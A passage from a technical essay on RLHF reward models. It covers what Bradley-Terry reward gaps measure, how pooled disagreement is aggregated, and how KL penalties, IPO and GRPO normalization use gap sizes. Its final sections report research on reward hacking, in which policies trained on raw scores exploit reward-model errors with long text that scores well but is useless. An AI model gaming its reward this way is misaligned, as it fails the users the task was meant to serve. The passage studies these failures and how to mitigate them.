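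Comparing all the answers within one prompt would reveal this. Suppose a correct answer beats a misspelled one 99% of the time, and the misspelled one beats an answer with a dangerous dose 99% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the correct answer should then beat the dangerous one with odds of 99 × 99, or 9,801 to 1. If the dissenting judgments are lapses, it will win only 99% of the time, and no set of scores can match all three rates. With equal numbers of judgments for each pair, the best fit puts the misspelled answer 3.9 points below the correct one and the dangerous answer 7.8 points below. Without the misspelled answer, the 99% win rate would put the dangerous answer only 4.6 points below, so adding it widens the gap even though the dose is no more dangerous.

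Davidson and Marschak discuss choices that people always make the same way. They quote an adage from psychophysics that equally often noticed differences are equal "unless noticed always or never". People always choose six cents over five cents, and they always choose $5,000 over nothing. Davidson and Marschak's definition of utility would make these two differences in utility equal, which they call "intuitively absurd". They avoid the problem by assuming that every choice probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. This assumption covers every pair of options in the set, so leaving out the lopsided comparisons would not be enough. They also suggest writing the adage's exception into the definition, but warn that this repair may not be trivial.

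A reward gap can also be small when the difference matters a lot. Suppose two programs look almost identical, but one has a bug that would destroy a user's data. If labelers find the bug only a fifth of the time and otherwise guess, they prefer the working program 60% of the time. The reward gap is then 0.4, less than a tenth of the gap for the misspelling.

### One label per pair

The choice rates so far have come from repeated judgments, but a pair labeled only once has no choice rate to convert into a reward gap.

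A theorem that Fang and colleagues attribute to Ford (1957) specifies when separate Bradley-Terry scores have a finite best fit. For every split of the items into two groups, some item in each group must have beaten some item in the other. A single comparison between two responses fails this condition because the loser has beaten nothing. A full ranking of nine responses also fails it because the top response never loses.

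Regularization, a penalty on large values, keeps the fitted gaps finite but also helps set their size. With a single label and a penalty of λ/2 times the squared gap added to the loss, the gap that minimizes the loss is 1.6 for λ = 0.1, 3.4 for λ = 0.01 and 5.2 for λ = 0.001. The gap more than triples because the engineer changed λ, even though the person's answer stayed the same. Stopping training early has a similar effect.

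A reward model also infers gaps from similar pairs, whose labels can conflict even when no labeler hesitated over any single pair. Suppose a crude network scores responses only by their length, and the longer response wins 75% of comparisons between responses of particular lengths. The best fit gives each of these pairs a gap of 1.1 in favour of the longer response. Yet labelers might be certain about every pair, preferring the longer response in three quarters of them because it is more complete and the shorter one in the rest because the longer one rambles. The gap then reflects how well length predicts the winner. A better network could separate the two kinds of pair and would give both much larger gaps, in opposite directions. A finite gap is therefore not by itself evidence that anyone hesitated, though learned gaps may still track strength of preference to some degree, as the work on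 ResponseRank, a method for learning that strength, argues.

### How training stretches gaps

The training procedure also affects gaps through the network's representations. A representation is the list of numbers that the network computes for a response just before its last layer turns them into a score. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When Distance Distracts*, worked out how strongly each comparison changes the network. For the last layer, the size of the gradient is exactly

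(1 − sigmoid(gap)) · ‖h_w − h_l‖,

where h_w and h_l are the representations of the chosen and rejected responses. The first factor is the prediction error, which should drive learning. The other is the distance between the representations. For the rest of the network, they derive an upper bound of the same form, assuming that the representations change smoothly with the weights.

Suppose two pairs both start with a gap of zero, but the responses in one pair are ten times as far apart. The prediction error is 0.5 for both, so the distant pair produces a gradient ten times as large. When plain gradient descent updates the last layer on a pair, that pair's gap changes in proportion to the square of the distance between its responses, so the distant pair's gap grows a hundred times as much. Enough repeated judgments and training could remove this difference, because each gap would settle where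 the predicted rate matched the observed one. With one label per pair and a single pass over the data, the gap partly reflects how far it had moved when training stopped.

Xie and colleagues grouped response pairs with nearly equal reward gaps and found that, within each group, gradients still grew with the distance between the two responses' representations. On RewardBench, a test set of response pairs with known winners, reasoning pairs had the closest representations and the smallest gradients. A correct program and a copy with one logical error are nearly the same text, whereas a refusal looks very different from a harmful answer.

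Their correction, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by the recent average distance divided by that pair's distance. They trained two small models, gemma-2b-it and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on 80,000 comparisons from Unified-Feedback, a mixed dataset. Accuracy on reasoning pairs rose from 75.4% to 80.7% for Gemma and from 71.7% to 76.9% for Llama. Average accuracy over all four categories rose less, from 72.3% to 73.6% for Gemma and from 75.2% to 77.0% for Llama. On a second dataset, Llama gained 7.6 points on reasoning but lost 2.2 on chat and 1.1 on safety.

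These results make it likely that distance distorts learning, especially for subtle pairs. They do not show that NormBT's gaps measure strength of preference better, because RewardBench checks only which response gets the higher score. The correction also relies on the running average, without which gemma's reasoning accuracy fell to 65.0%.

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, studied how a reward model's scores spread out during training. A score is the product of the length of the last layer's weight vector, the length of the response's representation and the cosine of the angle between them. The weight vector's length stayed near its starting value of 1, while the representations of chosen and rejected responses moved apart. The distances between them also became more varied, with a long tail of very large ones. Hong and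 colleagues connect this to overconfidence in ordinary classifiers, whose outputs keep growing after the training examples are already classified correctly.

One study trained models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on 51,200 comparisons, using an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the ground truth. It then tested them on new prompts, with responses either from the 17 language models used for the training data or from four others. Agreement with ArmoRM's rankings was measured by Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. It fell from 0.705 with responses from the original 17 models to 0.587 with responses from the other four.

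Their remedy is batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization, which takes the square of the average score in each training batch, multiplies it by a weight λ, and adds it to the loss. This made the lengths of the representations vary less and improved agreement with ArmoRM on all the test sets. They then trained 8-billion-parameter models on a public preference dataset and tested them on RM-Bench, which includes pairs with subtle differences. With λ = 0.01, accuracy on hard pairs rose from 47.8% to 55.7%, but accuracy on easy pairs fell from 88.4% to 81.9%. Overall accuracy was almost unchanged, at 70.0% compared with 70.1%. The spread of scores also affects the policy. With λ = 0.001, reinforcement learning produced responses averaging 1,337 characters instead of 2,180, with a slightly higher win rate.

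It is less clear why the penalty works. As Hong and colleagues define it, its derivative is proportional to the batch's average score and is the same for every response in the batch. However, they give a gradient proportional to each response's own score and describe the penalty as restraining extreme scores. Scores of +10 and −10 in a pair cancel out in the batch average, just as +1 and −1 do. The penalty therefore acts directly on the overall level of the scores, which comparisons don't determine, and can affect gaps only indirectly through the shared network.

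One of their comparisons suggests that gap sizes are worth keeping. A loss that divides each gap by the combined size of the two scores did worse than the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss in every test. That division caps the gap at 1.4, so the model cannot predict a choice rate above about 80%. The worse results could mean that large gaps contain useful information, or only that the cap made the loss harder to fit.

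### Testing gaps against repeated choices

A reward gap can still give the log-odds of choosing one option over the other. To test whether it does, engineers can set aside pairs from training, collect many judgments of each, and compare the observed choice rates with the predicted ones. Pairs with a gap of 1.1, for example, should split about 75 to 25. If the observed splits are consistently closer to even, the gaps are too large.

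Repeated judgments matter because gaps can be right on average but wrong for every pair. With one label per pair, a group of pairs with gaps of 1.1 could show the predicted 75% even if judges were unanimous about half of the pairs and evenly divided about the rest. Twenty judgments of each pair would usually show the problem, since some pairs would split 20 to 0 and others about 10 to 10.

Large gaps are much harder to check. If 100 independent judges compare a pair, they will all agree 37% of the time when the true choice rate is 99%, and 90% of the time when it is 99.9%. A hundred judgments are therefore often too few to distinguish a gap of 4.6 from one of 6.9. Thurstone allowed for this when fitting scales, using a formula that gives a choice rate of 55% about nine times the weight of a rate of 99%.

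A model that passes the test predicts how often these judges would choose each response on pairs like the ones tested. A model that gives both the misspelling and the dangerous dose a gap of 4.6 would pass, because judges reject each 99% of the time.

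## What does the gap measure when judges disagree?

A choice rate of 60% can come from one person who wavers between two responses, or from a crowd in which 60% firmly prefer the first. Reward models mostly learn from crowds, and the pooled labels don't record who gave each one. The gap then reflects how many people take each side. A trivial misspelling can therefore produce a large gap, because almost everyone prefers the correct spelling, while an even split over two answers about abortion produces a gap of zero, however much each side cares.

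Suppose 60% of people mildly prefer response A and 40% strongly prefer response B:

| | Utility of A | Utility of B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of people | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 40% of people | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.66 |

If everyone always picks the response they like better, A wins 60% of comparisons and the fitted gap is ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.4 in A's favour. But B's average utility is 0.26 higher than A's. Collecting more labels would make the estimate of 0.4 more precise without bringing it closer to the difference in average utility.

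When people choose noisily, the pooled gap partly reflects how strongly they prefer each option. Suppose 60% of people prefer A, 40% prefer B, and each person's choices follow a Bradley-Terry model. If the personal gap is 1 for A's supporters and 4 for B's, A wins only 45% of comparisons, and the pooled gap correctly favours B. If the personal gaps are 3 and 6, A wins 57% and the pooled gap favours A by 0.3, although the average personal gap still favours B by 0.6. This happens because B's supporters already choose B almost every time, so a stronger preference hardly changes how often they choose it.

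### The Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical AI assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their comparisons teaches the assistant to mention the grant less. This spares most users a small inconvenience and deprives the others of information they need to pay for college.

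The students' income is an example of what they call hidden context, meaning anything that affects a judgment but is not an input to the reward model. They prove that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to such data ranks responses by Borda count, the voting rule in Zhao and colleagues' example. Here, a response's Borda count is its average win rate against the others. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model flexible enough to give every response its own score. Under these assumptions, the loss is lowest when each response's total predicted wins match its total observed wins, so a response that wins more often overall gets a higher score.

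With two responses, the Borda count is a majority vote, which is why A beats B in the table. With three, it can also overrule the majority. Suppose 60% of people rank A first, B second and C third, and the other 40% rank B first, C second and A third:

| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda count | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 | 0 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 | 0.3 |
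| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 | −1.2 |

B scores 0.3 higher than A, although 60% of people prefer A to B. Without C in the data, A would score 0.4 higher than B. So the gap between two responses depends on which other responses people compared them with.

The majority's choice may also have the higher average utility. If A, B and C are worth 1, 0.3 and 0 to the larger group and 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to the smaller one, their averages are 0.68, 0.38 and 0.12. The majority then prefers the response with the higher average in every pair, but the reward model still ranks B first. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that such cases exist. They also point out that people can gain by lying under the Borda count. If A's supporters claimed to prefer C to B, B's count would fall to 0.4 and A would rank first.

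Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that a response's Borda count is the average of its percentile in each person's own ranking, which limits how much a strong preference can count. A low-income student may value the answer about the grant far more than any other, but can only rank it first. The researchers add that playing down extreme preferences is sometimes desirable, since catering to the people with the most extreme views could be dangerous.

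The Borda ranking matches average utility when hidden context acts like random noise that is independent and identically distributed across responses. But in general, no deterministic algorithm can recover even the order of the average utilities from these comparisons. If the 60% in the first table cared strongly and the 40% mildly, A would have the higher average, but every label would stay the same. DPO has the same problem. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that DPO replaces the reward model with an implicit reward difference without adding a theory of whose preferences count.

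### How much can pooling cost?

*Distortion of AI Alignment*, by Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, uses a model in which comparisons are more likely to reveal how strongly users prefer one response to another. Every user follows a Bradley-Terry model with personal utilities between 0 and 1 and the same temperature β, the inverse of the noise size s used earlier. At β = 4.6, a user picks a response with utility 1 over one with utility 0 99% of the time. Repeated judgments from one user would reveal that user's utilities, but each user gives only one anonymous comparison, and utilities differ between users.

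Pooling comparisons from users who disagree loses information, even with unlimited users. Suppose users choose between many responses according to a Bradley-Terry model with β = 4.6. For 10.5% of users, one response has a utility of 1 and the rest have a utility of 0. For the other 89.5%, that response has a utility of 0 and each of the others has a utility of 0.05. The first group chooses that response 99% of the time and the second group chooses it 44% of the time, so it wins half its comparisons overall. All the other pairs also split evenly, because each user values those responses equally. No method can therefore identify that response from the pooled comparisons, even though its average utility is 0.105 and that of every other response is 0.045.

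The sigmoid's curvature causes the loss. The curve is steep near zero, where a utility difference of 0.05 shifts the choice rate by 5.7 percentage points. It flattens further out, so a difference of 1, twenty times as large, shifts the rate by only 49 points. Per unit of utility, the mild preference therefore moves the pooled rate 2.3 times as much as the strong one. If choice rates rose linearly with utility differences, pooling would preserve the average difference.

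The ratio between the two slopes gives the general lower bound on distortion when each user provides one comparison:

(β / 2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

This is 1.08 at β = 1, 2.34 at β = 4.6 and 5.0 at β = 10. More reliable judges make the worst case worse, because choices that always follow the order of the utilities reveal nothing about intensity. For large β, the known bounds are:

| Method | No KL limit | With a KL limit |
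|---|---|---|
| Any method | At least about β/2 | At least about β/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | At least about β, at most proportional to β² | At least exponential in β, and unbounded for some ways of choosing pairs |
| Nash learning from human feedback | About β/2 | About β/2 |

The KL limit caps how far the policy can move from the starting model, and Gölz and colleagues show that the usual KL penalty leads to the same policies. The limit hurts RLHF when most comparisons involve a response that the policy cannot reach. Let β = 10, and suppose almost everyone values response c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0, while one user in 5,000 values only b, at 1. Both a and b nearly always lose to c, but b beats c slightly more often than a does because of the few users who value it. If comparisons with c outnumber those between a and b by 100,000 to one, b gets a higher score than a. A policy that starts out almost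 never producing c can do little except shift probability between a and b, so it moves towards b, whose average utility is one five-hundredth of a's.

This construction requires the compared responses to be very different from the starting model's output. Teams often compare responses from a model close to the one they are training. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the compared responses and the starting model's output have the same distribution.

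Nash learning doesn't use scores. Engineers train a model to predict which of two responses people would choose, then look for a policy that no other allowed policy beats more than half the time. The policy with the highest average utility is one of the allowed policies, so the trained policy wins at least half its comparisons against it. Converting that win rate into a statement about utility introduces the slope ratio once, which gives exactly the lower bound. The optimisation problem is harder, because the policy has to hold up against its strongest opponent. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) identifies this as the method's drawback, and reports that a Nash-trained summariser won 59.8% of comparisons against one trained with RLHF.

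A method with an optimal guarantee can still make the wrong choice. In the first table, Nash learning would also choose A, since A wins 60% of the time.

Serving different responses to different people can do better. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the bound to every group in a chosen list at once, even if the groups overlap. They tested their method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person. For the worst-off of six groups, their method's distortion averaged 1.08, against 1.28 for Nash learning on the whole population. Nash learning did worse than serving the four coffees at random, which gave 1.12, because it raised average welfare at the expense of several groups. These losses are mild compared with the worst cases. But the calculation assumes that equal ratings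 from different people are worth the same, and no comparison can check that.

### Keeping the disagreement

Engineers can also preserve the disagreement, either by learning a distribution of scores for each response, as Siththaranjan and colleagues do, or by training several reward models. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues ask that the models split on each pair of responses in the same proportion as the annotators, which they call pairwise calibration. If 60% of annotators prefer A to B, reward models carrying 60% of the total weight should score A higher.

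A small ensemble of reward models can approximate the split of opinion. If each of k randomly chosen people gets a model that reproduces their rankings, the squared error in the predicted shares averages at most 1/(4k), so 25 models give a typical error of about ten percentage points. In practice nobody observes complete rankings, so the researchers train one model at a time, each on the disagreement that the earlier ones fail to explain. On four datasets with several labels per pair, two to four models predicted the split better than any single model that always sides with the majority could. That baseline is easy to beat, since an ordinary Bradley-Terry model also predicts splits through its sigmoid.

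The ensemble captures how opinions vary but not how strongly people hold them. Calibration depends only on which response each model scores higher, so multiplying one model's scores by ten doesn't affect it. The models also don't correspond to real groups of people, because many different mixtures of opinion produce the same pairwise shares. Halpern and colleagues suggest showing users several answers, letting them pick a model, or sampling from the ensemble. None of these requires comparing how much different people care, unlike choosing the single answer with the highest average utility.

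### Can anyone compare strength of preference between people?

Many economists have said that the strength of feeling can't be compared between people. Narens and Luce (1983) quote the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons, who wrote of comparing feeling in two minds: "I see no means by which such comparison can be accomplished." Jevons argued that one mind might be a thousand times more sensitive than another, and nobody could tell if the ratio were the same for every feeling. In the first table, dividing all the utilities of B's supporters by ten would leave their choices unchanged, even between gambles, but the averages would become 0.364 for A and 0.336 for B, so A would win.

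The distortion results avoid this problem by assuming that every judge has the same β, so that no judge is more careful or more hurried than another.

Utilities can be added without being fully comparable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains that a sum needs a common unit across people but not a common zero. In Whitfill and Slocum's theorem, the zero of the reward could likewise differ from prompt to prompt.

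Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, replies that people make such comparisons all the time, for instance when deciding which friend would most enjoy a spare concert ticket. Differences in taste have causes, such as upbringing and experience, so people can estimate someone's utility from what they know about that person. These estimates are sometimes wrong, especially across cultures, but they are still meaningful. Harsanyi allows that comparison may fail for some kinds of enjoyment, such as that of very esoteric art. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice*, even Lionel Robbins, whose 1932 attack on such comparisons was especially influential, later explained that he had aimed to clarify their normative status.

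This defends the practice but doesn't give engineers a procedure. One common procedure sets each person's worst option to 0 and their best to 1. If A and B are the only options, A's supporters then have utilities of 1 and 0 and B's have 0 and 1, so the averages are 0.6 and 0.4, the same as the vote shares. Normalizing reflects intensity only if there are other options that people care about more or less. It can also be unfair. The philosopher Daniel Hausman objected that it treats a modest person's satisfaction with cheap food as equal to that of someone satisfied only by caviar.

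The other procedure measures everyone's preferences in a shared currency, such as money or time. If the 60% who prefer A would each wait one extra minute for it and the 40% who prefer B would each wait ten, B leads by 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4 minutes per person. For this to work, adding t units of the currency must raise each person's utility by t, whatever else that person has (Caradonna and Raines, 2026, *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*). Time often fails this test, because an extra minute of waiting matters more to someone in a hurry.

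The economist Paul Samuelson warned against adding up people's utilities in money terms, and Caradonna and Raines construct a case in which doing so reverses the ranking of two tax reforms. Several currencies can also fit the same preferences, and which option comes out best for everyone can depend on the currency used. Caradonna and Raines conclude that choosing a currency takes further economic or moral judgment.

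## How does training use the size of a gap?

Even with a single reward model and a single objective, how far training shifts the policy towards a response depends on how many reward points ahead that response is. Engineers train language models this way without settling how much each person's strength of preference should count.

### From gaps to probabilities

Training with a KL penalty looks for the policy π that has the highest average reward after subtracting β times its divergence from the starting model π₀. (Here β is the weight of the penalty, not the reliability of the judges as in the distortion bounds.) For one prompt, the quantity to maximise is

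Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · ln(π(y) / π₀(y)).

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution in a few lines. Setting the derivative for each response to zero, with a constant λ that keeps the probabilities summing to one, gives

r(y) − β · (ln(π(y) / π₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0.

The best policy therefore multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(r(y) / β) and rescales the results to sum to one. Dividing the probabilities of two responses removes the rescaling and any prompt offset:

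π(A) / π(B) = π₀(A) / π₀(B) · exp(gap / β).

A gap of 2.3 multiplies the odds of A over B by about ten when β = 1 and by about ten billion when β = 0.1.

Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, because the scores enter only through r / β. An error in the overall scale is therefore easy to correct by adjusting β. Errors in the relative sizes of gaps are harder to fix. In the earlier example, a careful judge's labels gave a gap of 3 and a hurried judge's gave a gap of 1 for the same improvement. At β = 1, training multiplies the odds by 20 on the careful judge's prompts and by 2.7 on the hurried judge's, and no single β makes the two factors equal.

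For the same reason, changing the scores while preserving their order usually changes the trained policy. Suppose three responses start out equally likely and score 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, training gives them probabilities of 9%, 24% and 67%. Cubing the scores keeps their order but raises the top response's probability to 99.9%. Adjusting β can't restore the original probabilities, because the original gaps are equal and the cubed ones differ by a factor of seven.

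The order of the rewards alone determines the outcome only as β approaches zero, when the best policy almost always gives the highest-reward response. But *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that when β is very small, any advantage in average reward outweighs closeness to the starting model. It predicts that a network unable to represent the ideal policy exactly will then collapse onto a few outputs.

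### When the labels are nearly unanimous

Gaps grow quickly as agreement nears 100%, so near-unanimous preferences have an outsized effect on the policy. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that if A always beats B, the Bradley-Terry gap is infinite and the best policy never produces B, however large the KL penalty's weight β is.

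Small samples often make preferences look unanimous. If people prefer A 80% of the time, three independent labels will all favour A 51% of the time, and a single label will always look unanimous. RLHF's reward model gives some protection against overfitting, because regularization and short training keep the gaps finite. DPO has no separate reward model, so Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues expect it to overfit more.

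RLHF and DPO can both be written as cases of one objective. It averages Ψ(P(y beats y′)), where y comes from the policy and y′ from the responses used for comparison, and subtracts a KL penalty weighted by β. If Ψ converts choice rates into log-odds and the Bradley-Terry model holds, the best policy is the same as for RLHF and DPO. Identity preference optimization (IPO) instead leaves the choice rates as they are, so a response's reward is its average win rate, which is the Borda count. The gap between two rewards can't exceed 1, so training can multiply the odds of one response over another by at most exp(1 / β).

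Suppose two responses, A and B, are equally likely, and A always beats B. If a response compared with itself counts as a tie, A's average win rate is 0.75 and B's is 0.25. IPO then gives A a probability of 62% at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 0.1, whereas DPO gives A a probability of 100% at any β.

IPO can also train directly on labeled pairs. Write h for the log of the factor by which training has changed the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one. The loss for a pair is

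(h − 1 / (2β))².

Let h be how much more strongly the trained model favors the chosen response over the rejected one than the reference model does, measured in log-probability. The DPO loss keeps falling as h grows, but the IPO loss rises again once h passes 1 / (2β). IPO gives every labeled pair this same target, whether the rejected response contains a misspelling or a dangerous dose, so any differences in the size of the learned gaps have to come from how often each response wins across the dataset.

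IPO therefore still uses the size of a gap, but measures it in percentage points instead of log-odds, so a rise from 50% to 60% counts as much as one from 89% to 99%. I don't see a general reason to think percentage points are closer to strength of preference. Their advantage is that the gap can't become enormous just because a few dissenters are missing from the data. The win rates also depend on the comparison responses. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) separates the role of these responses from that of the starting model.

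Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on toy problems with three or four possible responses. When each pair had one label, with A beating B and C, and B beating C, DPO learned to always choose A at every β they tried. IPO stayed closer to the starting policy as β increased.

In another of their results, DPO chose a response that beat one rival 99% of the time but lost to each of the other two 75% of the time, while IPO chose one that beat every rival 75% of the time. They say the 99% preference skewed DPO's choice. But a Bradley-Terry fit to uniformly drawn pairs ranks responses by average win rate, so DPO should have chosen the same response as IPO. The sampling or the optimisation may have caused the difference.

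*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) reports an early test in which language models trained with DPO and IPO both did significantly worse on HellaSwag, GSM8K and MATH after training on dialogue preferences unrelated to those benchmarks. IPO bounds the gaps, but this did not keep the model close enough to its starting point to preserve its other skills.

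### Dividing by the group's spread

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, handles sizes differently. It samples a group of responses to one prompt, scores them, and computes each response's advantage:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training raises the probability of responses with positive advantages and lowers the probability of those with negative advantages. Suppose two prompts have two responses each, scoring 0 and 1 for the first prompt and 0 and 10 for the second. The means are 0.5 and 5, and so are the standard deviations. Subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives both pairs advantages of −1 and +1, so the tenfold difference in the gaps has no effect on the advantages.

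*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two responses, GRPO keeps only the sign of the gap between their scores. This discards the sizes that the reward model learned from comparisons. Larger groups preserve the ratios between gaps within a prompt. For example, scores of 0, 1 and 2 give advantages of −1.2, 0 and 1.2, while scores of 0, 1 and 8 give −0.8, −0.6 and 1.4. But multiplying all the scores for a prompt by ten doesn't change the advantages.

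The division therefore removes the common unit that Whitfill and Slocum's theorem requires. When each group has one good and one bad response, GRPO computes the same advantages for the clinic and the magazine, even though they disagree about which prompt matters more. A team that had paid for scores with a common unit would lose that unit at this step.

Dividing by the standard deviation of a whole training batch preserves the relative sizes of gaps across prompts, because every prompt shares the same divisor. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) compares this with group scaling, which divides by the standard deviation of each prompt's own responses. In its example, seven of eight responses tie and one scores slightly higher. Group scaling gives the top response an advantage of 2.47 and the others −0.35, however small the difference, while batch scaling gives a small difference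 small advantages. If the difference is only noise, group scaling still produces a full-sized update in a random direction.

### Should the division stay?

The case for dropping the division by the standard deviation began with reasoning tasks, where a checker scores answers 1 or 0. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a "question-level difficulty bias", in which the division gives more weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. If the model succeeds half the time, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the division doubles the update. If it succeeds 2% of the time, the standard deviation is 0.14 and the division multiplies the update by about seven.

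Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, removes the division by the standard deviation of rewards and another division by response length. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with it scored 43.3% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, and its wrong answers didn't keep getting longer during training. Because Dr. GRPO removes both divisions, these results don't isolate the effect of removing the standard deviation.

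Later results on tasks with checkable answers are mixed. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* argues that the division acts as an adaptive step size, which helps when the reward surface curves more sharply on some prompts than on others. It reports more stable training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) found little difference on the same benchmark with a 1-billion-parameter model. After 80 steps, Dr. GRPO reached 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs, against 52.6% for standard GRPO, a difference no larger than the variation between runs. In *GDPO* (2026), removing the division when training on several rewards at once left a model with 0% correctly formatted outputs.

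Dividing by the standard deviation affects more than the speed of learning. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that it changes the training objective, whereas subtracting the group mean does not. In *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025), Vojnovic and Yun prove that GRPO settles on policies that differ from those given by the exponential formula for RLHF. *When Rewards Depend on the Group* measured the effect of the division using a reward that includes a bonus for diverse answers. The division moved the predicted endpoint by up to 0.19 in probability, and trained 9-billion-parameter models ended within 0.01 of the prediction.

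The evidence against the division is stronger for preference rewards. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 user prompts, and a reward model scored eight responses to each. Dropping the division raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 48.7% to 52.6%, and the win rate on Arena-Hard's creative writing prompts from 61.1% to 68.1%. GPT-4o judged both benchmarks, and the uncertainty intervals for the two creative writing results overlap slightly. The division made little difference on mathematics problems with 0-or-1 rewards.

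Li and colleagues explain this by treating each score as true quality plus noise. If all eight responses are about equally good, most of the spread in their scores is noise, and the division magnifies it. This explanation would account for the gains even if the reward model's gaps had no common unit. The experiment therefore supports dropping the division for noisy rewards, but it doesn't show that large gaps marked the prompts where improvement mattered most.

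### Bounding the reward

The exponential formula also magnifies the reward model's mistakes. Suppose the starting model gives a nonsensical response once in a million times, and the reward model wrongly scores it 20 points above everything else. With β = 1, the best policy gives that response 99.8% of the time. If rewards had to lie between 0 and 1, its probability could rise only to about three in a million. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues more generally that a KL penalty does not protect against heavy-tailed reward errors, whose probability falls more slowly than exponentially as their size grows.

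Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose such a bound, which they call Preference as Reward (PAR). They take a reference response from the starting model and use

sigmoid(score − reference score)

as the reward. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this is the predicted probability that people prefer the new response to the reference. Subtracting the reference score removes the prompt offset. Moving from level with the reference to one point ahead adds 0.23 to the reward, while moving from four points ahead to five adds only 0.01.

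They trained Gemma2-2B on about 33,000 examples with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that uses a second network, the critic, to predict rewards. The reward model picked the preferred response in about 70% of test pairs. After one pass over the data, DeepSeek-V3 compared each trained model's AlpacaEval answers with the starting model's:

| Reward used in training | Length-controlled win rate | Average length |
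|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Standardised by running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% | 3,183 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0% | 3,096 |
| Rescaled by running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 |

The starting model's answers averaged 899 in length. Training on raw scores produced text that scored well but was useless. In a similar run on another dataset, when a user asked how the price of a Caribbean trip compared with that of a Las Vegas trip, the model described beaches and resorts at length without comparing prices.

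### Better sizes or less exploitation?

PAR could help because choice probabilities measure improvement better than log-odds do, or because it reduces the reward the policy can gain from the reward model's errors. The table supports the second explanation. Standardising and min-max rescaling both preserve the ratios between gaps, apart from drift in the running statistics, so better relative sizes can't explain why one ended at 0.03% and the other at 67%. Each acts roughly like a change in β. Min-max rescaling compresses the scores into a range one point wide, which strengthens the KL penalty relative to the reward.

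Other tests by Fu and colleagues support the same conclusion. Raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the reward model's scores but improved the win rate, and so did a fixed ceiling on the reward. Averaging the weights of five reward models, which is meant to reduce their errors without changing the reward scale, reached a win rate of 60.7%. The clipped reward was also bounded, but its limits rose with the running mean, which is probably why it failed.

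The reward model's predicted preference for the trained model's answers also stopped tracking DeepSeek-V3's judgments above about 0.8. PAR gives little extra reward for raising scores beyond that level, but the bound on its reward would not by itself stop a policy from doing so. With the β of 0.005 used in these runs, raising the predicted preference from 0.8 to 0.9 would still multiply a response's odds by about 485 million if training reached its optimum. The protection must come largely from slower learning at high scores, a steadier critic and stopping before the optimum.

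PAR may still have some advantage from its shape. When Fu and colleagues trained for a second pass, the win rate fell with min-max rescaling but held up with PAR. However, they report that PAR barely improved the best checkpoint of a run. Its main benefit was keeping the policy good for longer, which gave engineers more time to stop training. If the sizes of PAR's rewards were much better measures of quality, the best checkpoint should have improved too.

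The gains from PAR also vary by model and algorithm. With PPO on a second dialogue dataset, Gemma2-9B's win rate fell to zero on raw scores but stayed stable with PAR, while Qwen3-4B-Base showed no clear benefit. With GRPO, Llama-3.1-8B's win rate fell from about 68% to 52% on raw scores and ended near 62% with PAR, while Qwen3-4B-Base did slightly better on raw scores, at 84% against 81%.

Fu and colleagues attribute the smaller effect under GRPO to its lack of a critic. GRPO's division of rewards by their standard deviation may also contribute. Two responses that score five and six points above the reference get PAR rewards of 0.993 and 0.998. If they are the only two in the group, GRPO rescales those rewards to −1 and +1, widening the gap again.

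## Can rewards for different objectives be added?

People want several things from a response, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, but training needs a single number. Engineers therefore often fit one reward model per objective and add the scores with weights:

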